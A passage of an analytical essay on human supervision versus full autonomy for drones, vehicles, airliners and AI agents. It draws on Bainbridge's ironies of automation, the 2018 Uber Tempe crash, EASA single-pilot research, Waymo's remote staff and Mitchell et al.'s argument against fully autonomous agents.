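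Researchers could test one dimension at a time, for example by hiding part of a drone's status from some operators and then changing the situation halfway through the mission. If Rauffet is right, those operators should do about as well as the others until the change, then fall sharply behind. The test would need separate measures of awareness and workload, because the dimensions affect one another. Distrust leads operators to check more, which raises their workload and leaves them less time to keep track of the drones.

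The scheme also treats the four dimensions as parallel, although accuracy partly results from the other three, and it doesn't compare the team with the machine alone. An operator who is well informed, suitably trusting and comfortably busy might accept 95% of a detector's right answers and catch 80% of its errors. Under Rauffet's scheme, there would be no obvious reason to call this team a failure, but if the detector is right 98% of the time, the team is right only 94.7% of the time.

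## The limits of full autonomy

If a well-informed operator can make a good detector less accurate, the flood agency may reasonably ask why it needs an operator at all. Many researchers would answer that full autonomy is a poor goal. That answer can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine is autonomous in every respect | The limits of any design | A machine that copes with every task and setting |
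| Machines left alone perform worse than teams | Comparisons on particular tasks | Tasks that the machine does at least as well alone |
| Machines should not be left alone even where they perform well | Moral and political reasons | A good reply to those reasons |

Someone can accept that every machine has limits and still want to let a drone work unsupervised on a task it does well. Even if the drone is proven to do that task well, the agency must still decide whether to let it declare a building empty.

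### Limits that every machine has

The "seven deadly myths" of Bradshaw and colleagues are these beliefs:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning a machine's development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
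6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Their argument against the fourth belief is that designers build every machine for certain tasks and conditions. A program may work very well within those conditions and fail badly just outside them, so no machine can perform competently in every situation. The same is true of people. A US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on the rest of the team, and the team depends on other units. The Defense Science Board made the same comparison in 2012, when it wrote that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

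This argument is sound, and it still holds for the AI agents of late 2026, which handle a far wider range of tasks than any machine of 2013. But it applies equally to people, so it is not a reason to supervise a machine more closely than a person.

The board also wrote that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is true but rules out almost nothing if choosing the town and setting the drone's limits is enough to count as supervision. By that definition, the agency supervises a drone that then searches for a whole day without contacting anyone.

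The seventh belief is that full autonomy is always desirable, so one task that goes badly without people is enough to disprove it. Full autonomy could still be the best choice for many other tasks. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that a designer can make a good case for minimising human involvement in some factory jobs.

### The ironies of automation

The claim that machines perform worse alone often rests on what happens when they fail. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate everything possible and leave the operator the rest. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both tasks harder.

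Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

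The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm is needed to detect problems, and then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator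 cannot check those decisions as they happen.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely practise. This is a problem for anyone who buys automation to save money. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) list lower staffing and less training among the benefits that military buyers wrongly expect. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a retrospective that shares its main title with Bainbridge's paper, a retired US accident investigator found the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved.

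The ironies are good evidence that a person who only watches makes a poor backup, but they do not show that the machine would do worse if nobody were watching. A designer can respond by giving the person more of the work, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator. A designer can also make the machine handle its own failures. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft cannot simply stop in flight.

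### The automation conundrum

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a general problem called the automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy and make it more reliable, operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they have to.

Invented numbers for three versions of the flood drones show what this could do to safety.

| Version | Dangerous failures per 1,000 hours | Share the operator catches | Failures that get through |
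|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Improved | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Advanced | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The improved drones are four times as reliable as the early ones, but the search is no safer because the operator has stopped paying attention. If regular practice kept the operator catching 60% of the improved drones' failures, the operator would miss only two. The advanced drones are the safest even though the operator catches none of their failures.

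So the conundrum implies that a machine can go through a dangerous period when it is good enough to make people inattentive but not good enough to work without them. It does not imply that reliability is bad. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly the operator's attention declines as the machine improves, which differs between tasks. An agency that tests only the drones would not notice the problem, since each version fails less often than the one before.

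### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

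| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet (107 m) away, and the software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner registers an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane | Still looking down |
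| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", again with no record of earlier movement | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and the software holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
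| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering disengages the software | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors reported no faults, so the machine's failures came from its design. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it gave the woman a new label, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It did not alert the operator during its one-second wait, which Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the wait, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the severity of the impact.

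The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

Uber had several warnings that this could happen. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to deal with people crossing mid-road, so it could have foreseen a pedestrian there. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, yet supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. Uber had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it removed the second person from each car, partly to run more cars.

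Uber's engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research also found that a standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

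The Uber crash is weak evidence that machines do worse alone, because the car had a human operator. Its software held off braking so that the operator could brake, while she relied on the software to watch the road, which made them codependent. An attentive person would probably have saved the pedestrian, and a simpler automatic brake that needed no person might have too. Before it resumed testing, Uber adopted both remedies by putting two people in each car, with a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away, and by keeping Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

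### One pilot at the controls

Airliners are highly automated, and manufacturers have proposed flying them with fewer pilots. On long flights, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2025 EASA concluded that research could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, the cruise arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

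EASA's main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after waking (sleep inertia), physical needs such as using the toilet, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and how to detect that the lone pilot was incapacitated. Of these, only the loss of cross-checks is mainly about flying skill.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes while the other rested, whereas current guidance limits a pilot's nap in the cockpit to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. When a problem ended the rest early, crews struggled to work as a team again, partly because the woken pilot had missed so much. Most participants also found it hard to keep to the recovery period. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain who had just woken up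 to stay out of an emergency.

These results fit Bainbridge's point that a person needs time to build up a picture of the situation, but they leave many questions unanswered. The experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance after an early wake-up, although earlier research suggests that the inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The crews had no special procedure for briefing the woken pilot, though one might have helped. The manufacturers also did not give details of the systems meant to support these briefings, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well those systems would work.

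EASA's finding therefore means that the arrangement has not been proven safe, which does not prove that it is dangerous. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The simulator results do not establish that, and the federation's members have jobs at stake. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency's conclusion was unsurprising because it had already announced that cockpits would have to change first. EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and eases their workload, and to prove it on two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews.

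Regulators can draw on this method by requiring a new arrangement to be as safe as the old one before anybody depends on it. None of the research tested an airliner without a pilot, so it cannot show whether the machine alone would do worse.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxis come closer to such a test because nobody sits behind the wheel. Waymo's cars can still request help from a remote employee, for instance when a lane seems closed. The employee answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps driving.

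In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these employees were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one employee for every 43 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road and every employee were constantly busy, each car could get at most 84 seconds of help an hour on average and would have to drive itself more than 97% of the time.

Remote help of this kind cannot prevent a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car has to avoid collisions and bring itself to a safe stop without help, as SAE's level 4 requires. People help with unusual cases when there is time to consult them.

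A small staff can cope only if the cars need help at different times. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark lights as four-way stops, but they sent requests for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, compares the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars with benchmarks for human drivers. The robotaxis had substantially fewer crashes that caused injuries, which is strong evidence that a machine driving alone can do better than the people it replaces. The comparison did not include the same cars with attentive safety drivers, so it does not show that the machine does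 better alone than in a team. But given this result, anyone who claims that a safety driver would make the cars even safer needs to provide evidence.

### AI agents working alone

A software agent that writes a research report by itself may rely on its first attempt and fail to pick out the most important finding. It may also rate its own version above better work by a person. That would be a serious weakness in an agent working without human review, since a second copy of the same model might approve the first copy's mistakes.

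On other tasks, agents need very little help, and they often finish long software jobs by themselves. A likely reason for the difference is how agents find out about their mistakes. A proof checker, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, rejects an invalid step immediately, and a good set of software tests catches many errors, so an agent can correct itself without a person. But no program can reliably determine whether a research report emphasises the right finding. If this explanation is right, the length of a task is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone, and a long proof may need less human checking than a short summary.

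Even when an agent finishes a job alone, a team might have done better. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents alone and to agents with a human colleague, and grade both by the same standard. But where no program can check the work, a person who can judge it can probably still contribute.

### The case for leaving machines alone

The case for full autonomy is stronger than a list of myths suggests, because adding a person to a machine that performs better alone can make the result worse. The accuracy calculation shows how this happens, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that it is common. In 1983, Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid reduced performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

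Some tasks also leave people no time to intervene. Bainbridge accepted that when a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a nuclear reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft without people in the loop because commands from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems.

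Using too little autonomy also causes problems. The Defense Science Board, which often favors teamwork, found that the US military was underusing abilities that already worked, including automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and returning to base after losing the radio link. It blamed poor design, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust.

Finally, many supposed limits of machines have been overcome. The NTSB wrote in 2019 that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a person to monitor the road or take over. Within a few years, robotaxis were carrying passengers with no one in the driver's seat. In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues expected that even the most capable machines would, for the foreseeable future, remain limited in how generally they could reason and adapt. General-purpose agents now write software, design proteins and prove theorems that mathematicians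 had failed to prove for decades. An argument for a human role based only on what machines cannot yet do will probably need frequent revision.

Part of the argument for teams still holds, because it never depended on machines being weak. Bradshaw and colleagues cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use every improvement to do more, faster. If the flood agency gets drones that need no steering, it will probably send them to more towns, and someone will have to decide which town comes first. More capable machines can therefore shift human work from flying to setting priorities instead of eliminating it.

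The argument that people lack time to intervene also applies only to particular moments. Nobody can approve an emergency stop in 1.2 seconds, but people can decide beforehand how hard the car should brake and whether to tolerate false alarms. In the Tempe crash, those earlier decisions mattered more than anything the software did in the last second.

Overall, the evidence suggests that machines left alone perform worse on tasks where people notice errors that the machine misses and have time to correct them. This does not hold where the machine is much better or much faster than people.

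### Responsibility for what machines do

Suppose a drone searches buildings better than any operator. Someone could still object to letting it decide alone that a building is empty. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, only people are held responsible for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to give a machine. A fuller version of the argument has three premises:

1. When a decision causes serious harm, someone must answer for it.
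2. Only people, or organisations of people, can answer for it.
3. People can fairly answer only for what they could control.

The premises don't establish that a person must control every decision that could cause serious harm, because people can exercise control at different points. The agency that buys the drones, sets their limits and tests them on a sample of buildings has a good deal of control, even if nobody approves each decision. Similarly, a lift company is responsible for its lifts without having an attendant in each one.

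Keeping a person at the controls can even make responsibility less fair, and it gives no one more control if that person is there mainly to take the blame. The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. She had clearly neglected her job, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and disconnected the backup brake.

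Defenders of human control can reply that an agency responsible for drones from a distance can easily become responsible in name only. On this view, an agency does not control its drones if it cannot find out why one cleared a building or stop the others from doing the same. This is a good objection, and it leads to requirements that someone can check, such as records of each decision, a named official with the power to suspend the drones, and regular tests of buildings they have cleared. Having a person approve every decision is only one way to keep control.

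Bainbridge gave a more political reason for keeping people in high-risk systems, which is that the public will not accept such systems without them. That can justify keeping a person even when doing so does not make the system safer, since an agency needs residents' cooperation. But public attitudes change, and passengers who would once have refused to enter a driverless car now pay to ride in one.

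### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents by how much control people give up, from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. They argue that the risks to people grow at each step, with risks to safety the most serious, and recommend keeping people in control.

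One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A machine with authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war.

The example is powerful because the mistake would have been impossible to undo. Human checking was useful because the staff had a few minutes and independent evidence to compare. The Tempe operator had neither by the time she looked up. The example therefore supports human control over irreversible decisions that people are able to check, which is a narrower conclusion than a ban on fully autonomous agents.

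The ranking also fails to distinguish an agent that writes and runs code in a sealed test environment from one that can move money or switch off a power station. Both reach the top level, although the first can do little lasting damage because a programmer can delete everything it did. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that agents do not always stay where their developers put them, and that a limit on capability is easier to enforce than a limit on use. But many coding agents already write and run their own code, so a rule based on that ability would come too late, and restricting what agents can access seems more practical.

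Reversibility also has to compete with the cost of waiting.

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **The mistake is easy to undo** | The drone relabels a picture, and the operator reviews it later | The drone leaves its route at once to look at a waving figure |
| **The mistake is hard to undo** | The operator decides whether to end the search of a building | The drone has one life jacket and sees two people in the water |

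The first three cases are fairly easy. In the last, a wrong drop could lead to a death, but so could the delay while the operator looks at the picture. Suppose that in 100 such cases the operator's approval would prevent two fatal mistakes, but five people would drown while waiting for it. Requiring approval would then lead to three more deaths overall, even though each decision is irreversible.

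An opponent might still refuse to let a machine choose between two people. That is a coherent moral position, but the agency should know that three more people would die because of it. The agency could reduce the conflict by having people choose the rule in advance, for example that the jacket goes to whoever is struggling more, and by testing how well the drone applies it. It could also equip the drone with a second life jacket.
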